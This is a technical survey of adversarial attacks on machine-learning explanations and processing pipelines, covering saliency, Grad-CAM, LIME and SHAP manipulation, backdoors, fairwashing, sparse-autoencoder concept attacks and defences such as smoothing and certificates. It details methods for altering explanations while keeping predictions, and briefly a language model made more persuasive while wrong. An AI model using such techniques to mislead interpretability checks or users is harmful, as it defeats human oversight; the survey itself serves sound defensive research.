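# Adversarial attacks on machine learning explanations and on pre- and postprocessing pipelines

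## Explanations, processing steps and the ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models go wrong, and how to prevent it. Most of the research concerns the model alone. For example, an attacker alters a picture imperceptibly, and a classifier that had labelled it "dog" now labels it something else. But a model in use is one component among several, and an attacker can exploit any of them. Software decodes, resizes or tokenizes (cuts into word pieces) the input before it reaches the model, and other software turns the model's raw numbers into a decision. Many systems also show an explanation, such as a heat map over a picture or a ranked list of reasons. These explanations are called post-hoc when a separate method computes them after training, as is usually the case.

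### One decision, from file to action

Suppose that a bank opens accounts online and asks customers to photograph their identity cards. A phone uploads a compressed file of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The bank's server decompresses it, turns it upright, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colour values. A neural network turns those values into a score between 0 and 1 for "forged". The last step compares the score with two thresholds: below 0.2 the account opens, above 0.8 the application fails, and anything in between goes to a clerk, along with a heat map of the parts of the card that weighed most. In symbols:

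$$\text{output} = \text{post}(f(\text{pre}(x))), \qquad \text{explanation} = g(f, x)$$

Here $x$ is the raw file, pre is the preprocessing, $f$ is the model, post is the postprocessing and $g$ is the explanation method. "Pipeline" means the whole chain. The expression $g(f,x)$ comes from Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, where $x$ is the input that the model receives. In a full pipeline, the explanation method typically works on $\text{pre}(x)$, and the software then stretches the resulting map over the original photograph.

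Different people see different objects. The customer has $x$ and learns the output, usually only as a yes or no. The clerk sees the photograph, the output and the explanation. An auditor sees whatever outputs and explanations the bank provides. $\text{pre}(x)$ stays in the server's memory only briefly, and normally nobody looks at it.

### Six kinds of explanation

**Gradient attributions.** An attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, so that the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ taken at $I_0$. The map of these magnitudes,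 a saliency map, marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the image. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x^0$, often a black image, to $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

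For a differentiable model, these numbers add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$ (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses, according to the paper that introduced it.

**Grad-CAM.** The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ positions, add the maps up and keep only the positive part:

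$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture. The 2016 abstract describes the maps as robust to adversarial images, but it predates attacks aimed at the map itself. Baniecki and Biecek list at least three such attacks against Grad-CAM.

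**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model as a closed box. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many perturbed copies $z$ of the input, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple linear model $s$ to the answers, giving copies close to the original more weight $\pi_x(z)$:

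$$\min_s \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - s(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(s)$$

where $z'$ records which words or patches are present and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The method can be useful. In one test a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME revealed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

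**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

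which is its average contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Take a forgery score of 0.1 with nothing known, 0.5 given an odd typeface alone, 0.2 given a worn edge alone, and 0.9 given both. The typeface adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so it gets 0.55. The edge gets 0.25, and together they account for the rise of 0.8. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations which add up features in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares reproduce the model's output exactly, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The guarantee covers the exact values. In practice SHAP software samples, and commonly fills in "unknown" features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it queries the model on combinations that real data may never contain. LIME's perturbed copies have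 the same weakness.

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate another, such as a short decision tree offered as an explanation of a neural network. It is usually judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer. High fidelity does not show that the two models rely on the same features. For example, where postcode and ethnicity correlate, a tree that uses postcode can closely match a model that uses ethnicity.

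**Counterfactual explanations.** These describe a change to the input that would have led to a different result, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, in connection with European data-protection law. A common formulation looks for the input $z$ nearest to the original input $x$ that gets the desired answer $y^*$, minimizing $d(x, z)$ subject to $f(z) = y^*$. Attackers run nearly the same search to fool the model.

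### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model, or an explanation of it, give a wrong result. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, and in a query attack does this repeatedly to improve the input. The same terms also apply to explanation methods. Grad-CAM is a white-box method because it needs the network's internals, while LIME is a black-box method.

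Poisoning means tampering with data, usually the training data, so that the resulting model or explanation changes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows when the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on the identity card. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning.

Baniecki and Biecek write the ten most common attacks on explanations in a single notation. An arrow marks what the attacker changes, and a capital $X$ stands for a whole dataset.

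| Attack | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | $x \to x'$ | $g(f,x) \neq g(f,x')$, $f(x) \approx f(x')$ |
| Poisoning, by biased sampling | $X \to X'$ | $g(f,X) \neq g(f,X')$ |
| Poisoning, in training | $X \to X'$, hence $f \to f'$ | $g(f,X) \neq g(f',X)$ |
| Backdoor, fooling | $f \to f'$ and $x \to x'$ | $g(f,x) \neq g(f',x')$, $f'(x) \approx f'(x')$ |
| Backdoor, red herring | $f \to f'$ and $x \to x'$ | $g(f,x) \neq g(f',x')$, $f'(x) \neq f'(x')$ |
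| Backdoor, full disguise | $f \to f'$ and $x \to x'$ | $g(f,x) \approx g(f',x')$, $f'(x) \neq f'(x')$ |
| Model manipulation | $f \to f'$ | $g$ differs for all $x$, $f(x) \approx f'(x)$ |
| Adversarial model, against a local explanation | $f \to f'$ | $g$ differs for some $x$, $f(x) \approx f'(x)$ |
| Adversarial model, against a fairness metric | $f \to f'$ | $g(f,X) \neq g(f',X)$, $f(x) \approx f'(x)$ |
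| Trust manipulation | $g \to g'$ | $g(f,X) \neq g'(f,X)$, $g'(x) \approx f(x)$ |

The top row covers the 2019 attack on saliency maps by Ghorbani and colleagues, which was the first of its kind according to the survey. No row includes pre or post because the notation starts from inputs that are ready for the model, so it must be extended to cover attacks on those steps. An image-scaling attack, for example, changes a large photograph so that $\text{pre}(x')$ shows something else.

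### Who attacks, and with what control

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematization of research on attacks against post-hoc explanations, sorts attackers by how much they control. Some can change only inputs, and they usually have to keep the change below a set size, confine it to one region of the image, or find a single change that works on every image. Others can change the model by retraining its weights or building a different network. To pass a buyer's tests, the new model must come within a small margin of an unmanipulated model's accuracy or give the same answers on almost all inputs. An attacker who controls the whole system avoids this constraint, because the system can return the original model's predictions and take its explanations from somewhere else. Of the 31 entries in the paper's table of attacks, 16 involve changes to inputs alone and four involve the whole system.

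They also distinguish attacks by outcome:

- *Prediction kept, explanation changed.* Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, give the example of a CT scan on which the diagnosis stays the same while the highlighted region moves, so that a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.
- *Prediction changed, explanation kept.* A forged card passes, and the heat map looks just as it would have without the attack.
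- *Both changed.* The forged card passes because of a sticker, and the heat map points away from the sticker.

A defender has to decide which attacker to expect, because a defence against one can help another. If the bank requires heat maps to stay nearly constant under small changes to the photograph, it hinders an attacker who wants to change the map but helps one who wants to flip the decision while leaving the map unchanged. The bank could instead require the map to change visibly whenever the decision flips, but Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this would suit an attacker who wants to change both.

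The bank's customer is an outsider who controls only the photograph. Pachl and colleagues, however, find that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model and the explanation method, which points to developers or malicious insiders. The single-step attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) uses only the predictions and explanations that a system returns. On two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, it changed the explanations drastically without changing the predicted probabilities. But the attacker must still be able to obtain explanations, and this bank shows its heat maps only to clerks. A customer who just wants the account has more reason to attack the decision than the explanation.

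The supplier of the model is better placed to carry out an attack. Companies download networks or pay others to train them, and a test on ordinary identity cards will not reveal a backdoor if none of the cards contains its trigger.

Sometimes the attacker is the system's own operator, who doesn't need to break in. For example, a bank whose model penalizes applicants for their place of birth may want to convince an auditor that it doesn't. The bank can do this through fairwashing, which means using a misleading explanation or sample to make an unfair model look fair.

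When a language model writes the explanation, an attacker can also target the user's judgement. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a wrong answer in place and makes the accompanying text more convincing, through prompts, malicious fine-tuning, or software that rewrites the text before it reaches the user.

### What the deceived person can see

In the standard definition of an adversarial example, the only condition involving people is that they must not notice the change to the input. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, object that this leaves out anyone who looks at the output. A clerk who sees a crude forgery classified as "genuine" will stop it, given the time and authority. When nobody can step in, as with self-driving cars or the mass filtering of online content, the explanation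 hardly matters and the attacker only has to change the predicted class.

When a person sees the input, output and explanation together, the attacker has to make them consistent. Vadillo and colleagues examine the possible combinations. A correct decision with a wrong explanation can still do harm. If a bank rightly refuses a loan but gives a misleading reason, the applicant corrects the wrong thing and is refused again. If the decision is wrong and the explanation supports it, the person may trust the error more than they would without an explanation. An explanation that fits neither the wrong class nor the true one is the least likely to fool anyone. An ambiguous explanation can fit both, as when a heat map centred on the portrait suits "genuine" and "forged" equally well. An attacker can also exploit an expert's mistake. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly,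 the attacker can change the input so that the model confirms the misreading.

How convincing the explanation has to be depends on the viewer's expertise. Any of these combinations can succeed against someone with no expertise. A viewer with moderate knowledge expects the highlighted features to make sense, and Vadillo and colleagues think only ambiguity works against a real expert. Their framework is conceptual and includes no experiments. Some evidence comes from a study by Schneider and colleagues, summarized by Baniecki and Biecek. In it, 140 crowdworkers made 3,500 judgements on whether a model had correctly read the sentiment of film reviews, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. Crowdworkers judging film reviews are at the lower end of the expertise scale, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained document examiner would respond.

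Vadillo and colleagues also assume that the person and the model judge the same input. In the bank, however, the clerk opens $x$, while the network receives $\text{pre}(x)$. If an attacker has made the two differ, even an expert who examines the photograph carefully is not checking the picture that produced the score.

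## Small changes to an input that alter its explanation

The simplest attack on an explanation leaves the model and the explanation software alone and changes only the input. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that is too faint for a person to notice, keeps the predicted class and alters the explanation as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad \text{class}(x+\delta)=\text{class}(x)$$

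Here $D$ measures how far apart two explanations are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. In the targeted version, the attacker first chooses a map $t$ and then minimizes the distance between $g(f,x+\delta)$ and $t$. The image $x$ is the one the model receives, so an attacker who uploads a file must also ensure that the perturbation remains after decoding and resizing.

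### Moving the highlights

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou ran this search in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; conference version 2019) against simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions back through the network relative to a reference input. Each step of their attack computes the explanation, differentiates $D$ with respect to every pixel, shifts each pixel by 0.5 in the direction that raises $D$, and clips any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the intermediate image with the largest $D$ among those the model still assigns to the original class.

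Each attack uses a different choice of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the importance of the $k$ pixels that were originally most important. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the importance of a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network still classified an image as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

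Each step of the attack has to differentiate a gradient, and in most image networks the result is zero. These networks use ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which makes their output piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant on each piece. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of it. The attack still worked when they tested the final image on the original network.

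The main test used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and 512 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. With $\epsilon = 8$ (pixel values run from 0 to 255), random noise alone left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after, for all three explanation methods. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced both this overlap and the rank correlation of the whole map far more than noise did. SqueezeNet still assigned every picture to the same class, with almost the same confidence. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

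Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The noise result makes the change seem larger than it was, because a thousand pixels are only about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and a map can look much the same after a reshuffle among neighbouring pixels. The shift in a map's center of gravity agreed best with people's perception of change, and the mass-center attack was the strongest on that measure.

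Explanations that point to training examples are open to the same attack. An influence function estimates how much a training example $z_i$ contributed to the loss on a test picture $x$:

$$I(z_i, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{T}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $H_\theta$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Only the first factor depends on $x$, so a single gradient step is enough for an attack. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, with $\epsilon = 8$, only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five on average. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the training pictures offered as the reason were now roses.

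### Copying a heat map from another picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went for complete control over the map. They minimized a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|g(f,x') - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target $t$. The second holds the whole vector of class probabilities in place, which is stricter than keeping the winning class, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. They too replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, in the form

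$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most runs, so that the search started on a smooth surface and finished close to the real one. The final check was again on the original network.

The experiment used 100 random ImageNet pictures for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Each picture was altered to produce the explanation of another picture, so that a dog, for example, received the heat map of a cat. Measured by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered pictures stayed very similar to the originals. The network classified every picture as before, and the median change in its output vector was about 0.001. ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 gave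 comparable results. The target can also be text. In one demonstration, the heat map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated.

The six methods included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the layers by fixed rules rather than simply reporting a gradient. Avoiding raw gradients therefore does not by itself protect an explanation.

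### How an explanation can turn while the output stays put

A function of two inputs is enough to show the mechanism:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\; 10\cos(1000\,x_2)\big)$$

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 10)$, and a saliency map gives $x_2$ about 91% of the importance. If an attacker moves $x_2$ to 0.00157, a quarter of the sine wave's period, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes $(1, 0)$ and $x_1$ gets all the importance. The attacker can keep the output exactly the same by also lowering $x_1$ by 0.01, which doesn't affect the gradient.

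A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ adds at most $a$ to the output but up to $a\omega$ to the gradient and $a\omega^2$ to the second derivative. Here those limits are 0.01, 10 and 10,000. The second derivative limits how much the gradient can change between nearby inputs. Over a distance of 0.00157, the gradient can change by at most $10{,}000 \times 0.00157 = 15.7$, and it changes by 10.

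Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for networks. Take all inputs with exactly the same output as $x$. They form a surface, and the gradient stands perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output constant slides along the surface, and the explanation turns as fast as the surface bends. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for softplus networks, near a point where the gradient does not vanish,

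$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x,x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(x,x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. That distance matters because two pictures can be almost identical in a straight line and far apart along a folded surface. ReLU networks are the extreme case, since their surfaces have sharp creases at which the curvature is infinite. The bound covers the gradient method only. For a deep network I would expect $C$, which comes out of products of the layers' weight norms, to be far too large for the bound to certify anything.

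The number of inputs also affects how much an explanation can change. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a network with a single unit, $S = q(w^{T}x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. A perturbation $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ changes every importance score by the same relative amount, $\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\, q''/q'$. If the weights have total length 1 and similar sizes, $\|w\|_1$ is about the square root of the number of inputs, which is roughly 55 for the 32-by-32 colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 388 for pictures of 224 by 224. This fits their finding that explanations on CIFAR-10 were harder to attack. But because all the scores in this model change in proportion, their ranking stays the same, so the calculation explains the size of the effect but not why the highlights move. For the highlights to move, the network needs several units whose weights point in different directions.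 In such networks, the direction that changes the explanation fastest can also be at right angles to the one that changes the prediction fastest, which is why an attacker can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The attacks so far need the network's gradients. eXIAA, the one-step attack by Pesce and Wei, replaces them with a second picture. The attacker sends in the original, say a dog, and notes the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat". From a collection of cat pictures the attacker takes one that the model classifies with great confidence and obtains its explanation. The most positive fraction $k$ of that explanation marks the pixel values to copy, and the attacker blends them into the dog picture with a weight $\alpha$:

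$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x} \quad\text{at the marked positions}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture. Pesce and Wei tested this on pictures from 500 ImageNet classes, with Gaussian noise for comparison. The figures below are for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP. "Change" is the summed difference between the two explanations as a percentage of the original one, so it can exceed 100%. "Shift" is the average movement in the confidence of the predicted class, in percentage points.

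| Network | $\alpha$ | $k$ | Change, eXIAA | Change, noise | Shift, eXIAA | Shift, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 52.8 | 49.9 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 5.63 | 2.50 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 109.3 | 56.3 | 2.41 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 185.1 | 118.8 | 11.86 | 2.44 |

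At equal settings, eXIAA changes the explanation clearly more than noise does on ViT-B16, a transformer that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. On the convolutional ResNet-18 the margin is small, and noise does better at the faintest settings. eXIAA also disturbs the prediction more, which complicates the comparison. On ResNet-18 it changes the explanation by 52.8% while lowering confidence by 2.33 points, whereas noise at a wider setting changes it by 72.1% and lowers confidence by 2.50 points. On ViT-B16, eXIAA reaches 109.3% with a 2.41-point drop, and noise reaches 118.8% with a 2.44-point drop. Noise needs a stronger or wider setting to reach these figures and may be easier to see. Still, much of the measured change seems to be an effect that any disturbance has on pixel-level attributions, and the percentages do not show whether the highlights moved to places that would mislead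 a viewer.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and compares them. Its heat maps show how closely each patch of the picture matches a given text. Their attack, X-Shift, moves the patch vectors towards a wrong text, such as "ground", while keeping the vector of the whole picture close to the correct text, "bench". Each step computes gradients through the model, which usually counts as white-box access, although Babadi and Karimipour describe the attack as needing no access to the model's parameters.

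Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, no class probability changed by more than 0.004. The maps changed less than the paper's conclusions suggest. The paper measures their overlap as the number of top patches common to both maps divided by the number in at least one. The lowest value in the main results is 0.450, on ImageNet, which means that about 62% of the top patches stayed the same if both sets are equal in size. On Flickr30k the values ranged from 0.727 to 0.867, so at least 84% stayed the same.

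For sound, "too faint to notice" needs another definition, because the ear tolerates a change of a given size in one place and not in another. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, used masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it. They computed for each recording how much added sound would stay hidden, and penalized only the part of the perturbation above that threshold. Two further terms pushed the explanation away from the original and kept the prediction. The test covered 100 recordings from SONICS, a collection of real and AI-generated songs, three detectors of generated music, and explanations by Grad-CAM and LRP. For comparison they ran X-Shift, adapted to sound, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, without the masking term. These are median quality scores for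 the altered recordings:

| Detector | Attack | PESQ (best 4.5) | ViSQOL (best 5) | PEAQ (best 0, worst −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Masking | 4.06 | 4.64 | −2.00 |
| AST | PGD | 2.77 | 3.80 | −3.39 |
| AST | X-Shift | 3.87 | 4.46 | −1.80 |
| SpecTTTra | Masking | 3.77 | 4.15 | −2.55 |
| SpecTTTra | PGD | 2.76 | 3.79 | −3.39 |
| SpecTTTra | X-Shift | 3.74 | 4.48 | −2.10 |
| VGGish | Masking | 4.43 | 4.89 | −0.41 |
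| VGGish | PGD | 2.84 | 3.86 | −3.37 |
| VGGish | X-Shift | 3.78 | 4.31 | −2.16 |

The masking attack sounds much better than PGD on every detector, but it comes close to inaudible on all three scores only on VGGish, the convolutional detector. On the PEAQ scale, −2 means a difference that listeners find slightly annoying. The scores also come from software that imitates listeners. Kitłowski and colleagues rank the combinations of detector and attack by how much the explanation map changed, taking quality into account. AST, a transformer, was the easiest to manipulate (mean rank 3.00) and SpecTTTra, also attention-based, the hardest (7.83), so the type of architecture alone does not determine how easily a detector's explanations can be manipulated. Changes were easier to hide in dense rock and electronic music than in sparse classical recordings with silences.

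### Text, and features inside language models

An attacker can shift a pixel by eight brightness levels, but the smallest change to a text replaces a character or a word, which a reader may well notice. It is also harder to define what an attribution for text should measure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every such method compares the input with some reference. For an image, the reference may be a black or blurred picture, and for a sentence, one option is a paraphrase. Changing the reference changes the scores, even when there is no attack.

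Some methods for language models use perturbations to produce the explanation. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds bounded noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and scores the tokens by how well the model's prediction withstands the noise. Across six language models and three tasks, the method outperformed its competitors on faithfulness and on whether another model could recover the answer from the top-scoring tokens. These tests used ordinary inputs, and a method that passes them can still fail when an attacker chooses words to distort its explanations.

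Other researchers look inside the model. At each layer a language model represents a token as a long vector $h$, in which a single number rarely corresponds to one recognizable idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad h \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training penalizes nonzero $z_i$, so most of them are zero for any given text. Researchers collect the texts that activate feature $i$ most strongly and use them to give the feature a label, such as "legal language". The list of active features serves as an explanation of what the model represents at that point.

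*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tested how easily an input can change this list.

In one example from *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), replacing "Depot" with "UITableView" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" reduced the overlap in concepts from 100% to 23.8%. A case study on the language model Gemma2-9B switched off two features with recognizable meanings.

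These results are harder to interpret than those for pictures. UITableView is a programming term, so a reader would notice the change immediately, and the new headline means something different. If the language model processes the two headlines differently, the features should differ too. The example would count as an attack on the explanation only if the model processed both headlines similarly but the features differed.

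### Whether the model or the method is fragile

The same difficulty arises for pictures, and Ghorbani and colleagues raise it as an objection to their own title. The network's sensitivity to tiny changes is different at the perturbed input, and the saliency map shows this correctly. In their words, "it's doing what it is supposed to do". On this view, the network is fragile rather than the explanation. The two-input function supports this view, since $(1,10)$ and $(1,0)$ are both correct gradients.

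But a clerk who looks at a heat map wants to know what the decision rested on, and has little interest in tiny changes. In the example, $x_2$ can never move the output by more than 0.02, whereas $x_1$ can move it by any amount. A map that gives $x_2$ 91% of the importance therefore misleads her even if nobody has tampered with anything. Integrated gradients do better here. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, they attribute 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ at the point $(1,0)$, and 1 and 0.01 at $(1, 0.00157)$. This may partly explain why they resisted Ghorbani's attacks best.

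So the choice of method is at fault when the map shows something other than what its reader wants to know. A security engineer may want the same map that misleads the clerk, because it shows where a tiny change has a large effect, which is also where an attacker would try to flip the prediction. People who blame the method try to fix the problem by smoothing the explanation, while those who blame the model retrain the model.

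### Defences, and an attacker who knows of them

SmoothGrad smooths an explanation by adding random noise to the input many times, typically 10 to 50, and averaging the resulting maps. Dombrowski and colleagues propose $\beta$-smoothing, which takes less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It computes the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, using a small $\beta$ of around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. They prove that for a one-layer network, averaging over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, the two methods produce maps that look similar.

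Smoothing restores the original map if the attacker does not expect it. An attacker who does can include the smoothed explanation in the loss and attack it directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such targeted attacks for each setting. The manipulated maps matched their targets less well than without smoothing, even though the perturbations were as large or larger. They call the smoothed methods substantially more robust, which seems fair, though they were testing their own defence and other attackers might try harder to break it.

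The two-input function shows why smoothing helps but doesn't fully prevent these attacks. Averaging its gradient over noise in $x_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.005 shrinks the second component by a factor of $e^{-12.5}$, from 10 to less than 0.0001, so the original attack no longer works. But if the function also had a coarser ripple, $0.1\sin(100\,x_2)$, the same noise would leave 88% of that ripple's gradient, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing would use it instead. This attack would need a step ten times as long and would change the output ten times as much. Wider noise would remove this ripple too, but the map would then describe a broader neighbourhood and less of the specific picture.

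Other defences reduce the network's curvature during training. The designer can add a penalty to the training loss, such as $\lambda\|H\|$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, or penalise only the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Noppel and Wressnegger list several versions and note that most rely on approximations because second derivatives take a lot of computation. Ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights small, also limits the curvature and requires little extra computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) looks for other indirect ways to flatten the network. It adds that in vision transformers the robustness of attention-based maps depends instead on how widely the attention spreads.

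A white-box attacker does not need to adapt the attack to these defences, because the search already runs on the flattened network. How well the defences work depends on whether the network is also flat away from the training images, since training enforces flatness only at the points where it evaluates the penalty, and the attacker can search elsewhere.

A certificate guarantees a limit on how much any perturbation within a given radius can change an explanation. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so one can compute the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside its region. No perturbation within that ball can change the raw gradient, whatever the attacker knows. For gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, Levine and colleagues obtained a probabilistic guarantee that a minimum share of the top $k$ features remains in the top $k$ within a given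 radius. Both certificates apply to gradient-based explanations, and Noppel and Wressnegger list guarantees for other methods as an open problem.

**Averaging several methods.** An attack on one explanation method often fails against others, so an average of several methods' maps is harder to manipulate. Noppel and Wressnegger add that attacks do transfer between related methods, and also when the attacker designs them to transfer. An attacker who knows about the averaging can target the average itself. If every method is differentiable, so is their mean, which can then replace $g$ in the two-term loss.

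Averaging may also reduce the effect of a bad map without removing it. In the two-input example at $x_1 = 1$, the gradient gives $x_2$ 91% of the importance before the attack and integrated gradients give it none, so their average gives it 45%. After the attack, the average gives it less than 1%, so averaging has halved the change but not prevented it. The methods can also disagree without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The average of such maps may not correspond to anything the model does.

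### What papers mean by a robust explanation

Results on these defences are hard to compare because the word "robust" has no fixed meaning. Noppel and Wressnegger classify definitions by which pairs of inputs they cover and what they require of the explanations for those inputs. A definition may cover all pairs, only pairs within a distance $\delta$, only pairs with the same predicted class, or only pairs that meet both conditions. It may require that the explanations be identical apart from scale, that they differ by at most a fixed amount, or that they differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs (Lipschitz continuity).

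Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" to mean the Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between two explanations to $K$ times the distance between their inputs. Ivankay and colleagues use it to mean a fixed limit on the difference between the explanations of nearby inputs of the same class. The Lipschitz condition is stricter, because within a distance $\delta$ it implies a fixed limit of $K\delta$, while an explanation that makes tiny jumps can respect the fixed limit and violate the Lipschitz condition for every $K$. But the Lipschitz condition guarantees little when $K$ is large. The two-input function satisfies it with $K = 10{,}000$, yet its explanation changes completely within a distance of 0.00157.

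Some definitions of robustness compare explanations only between inputs that the model assigns to the same class. They do this because two nearly identical pictures on either side of a decision boundary may be classified as "dog" and "cat", and explanations of different classifications can reasonably differ. But robustness under such a definition does not protect against an attacker who also changes the class. Even a strict test on a few hundred pictures shows robustness only around those pictures.

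None of these definitions requires the explanation to be correct. Software that returned the same blob in the middle of every picture would satisfy all of them. Training methods can address correctness by fitting the maps to regions that people have marked as relevant. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) observes that earlier work either did this or kept the maps stable under attack, but seldom both.

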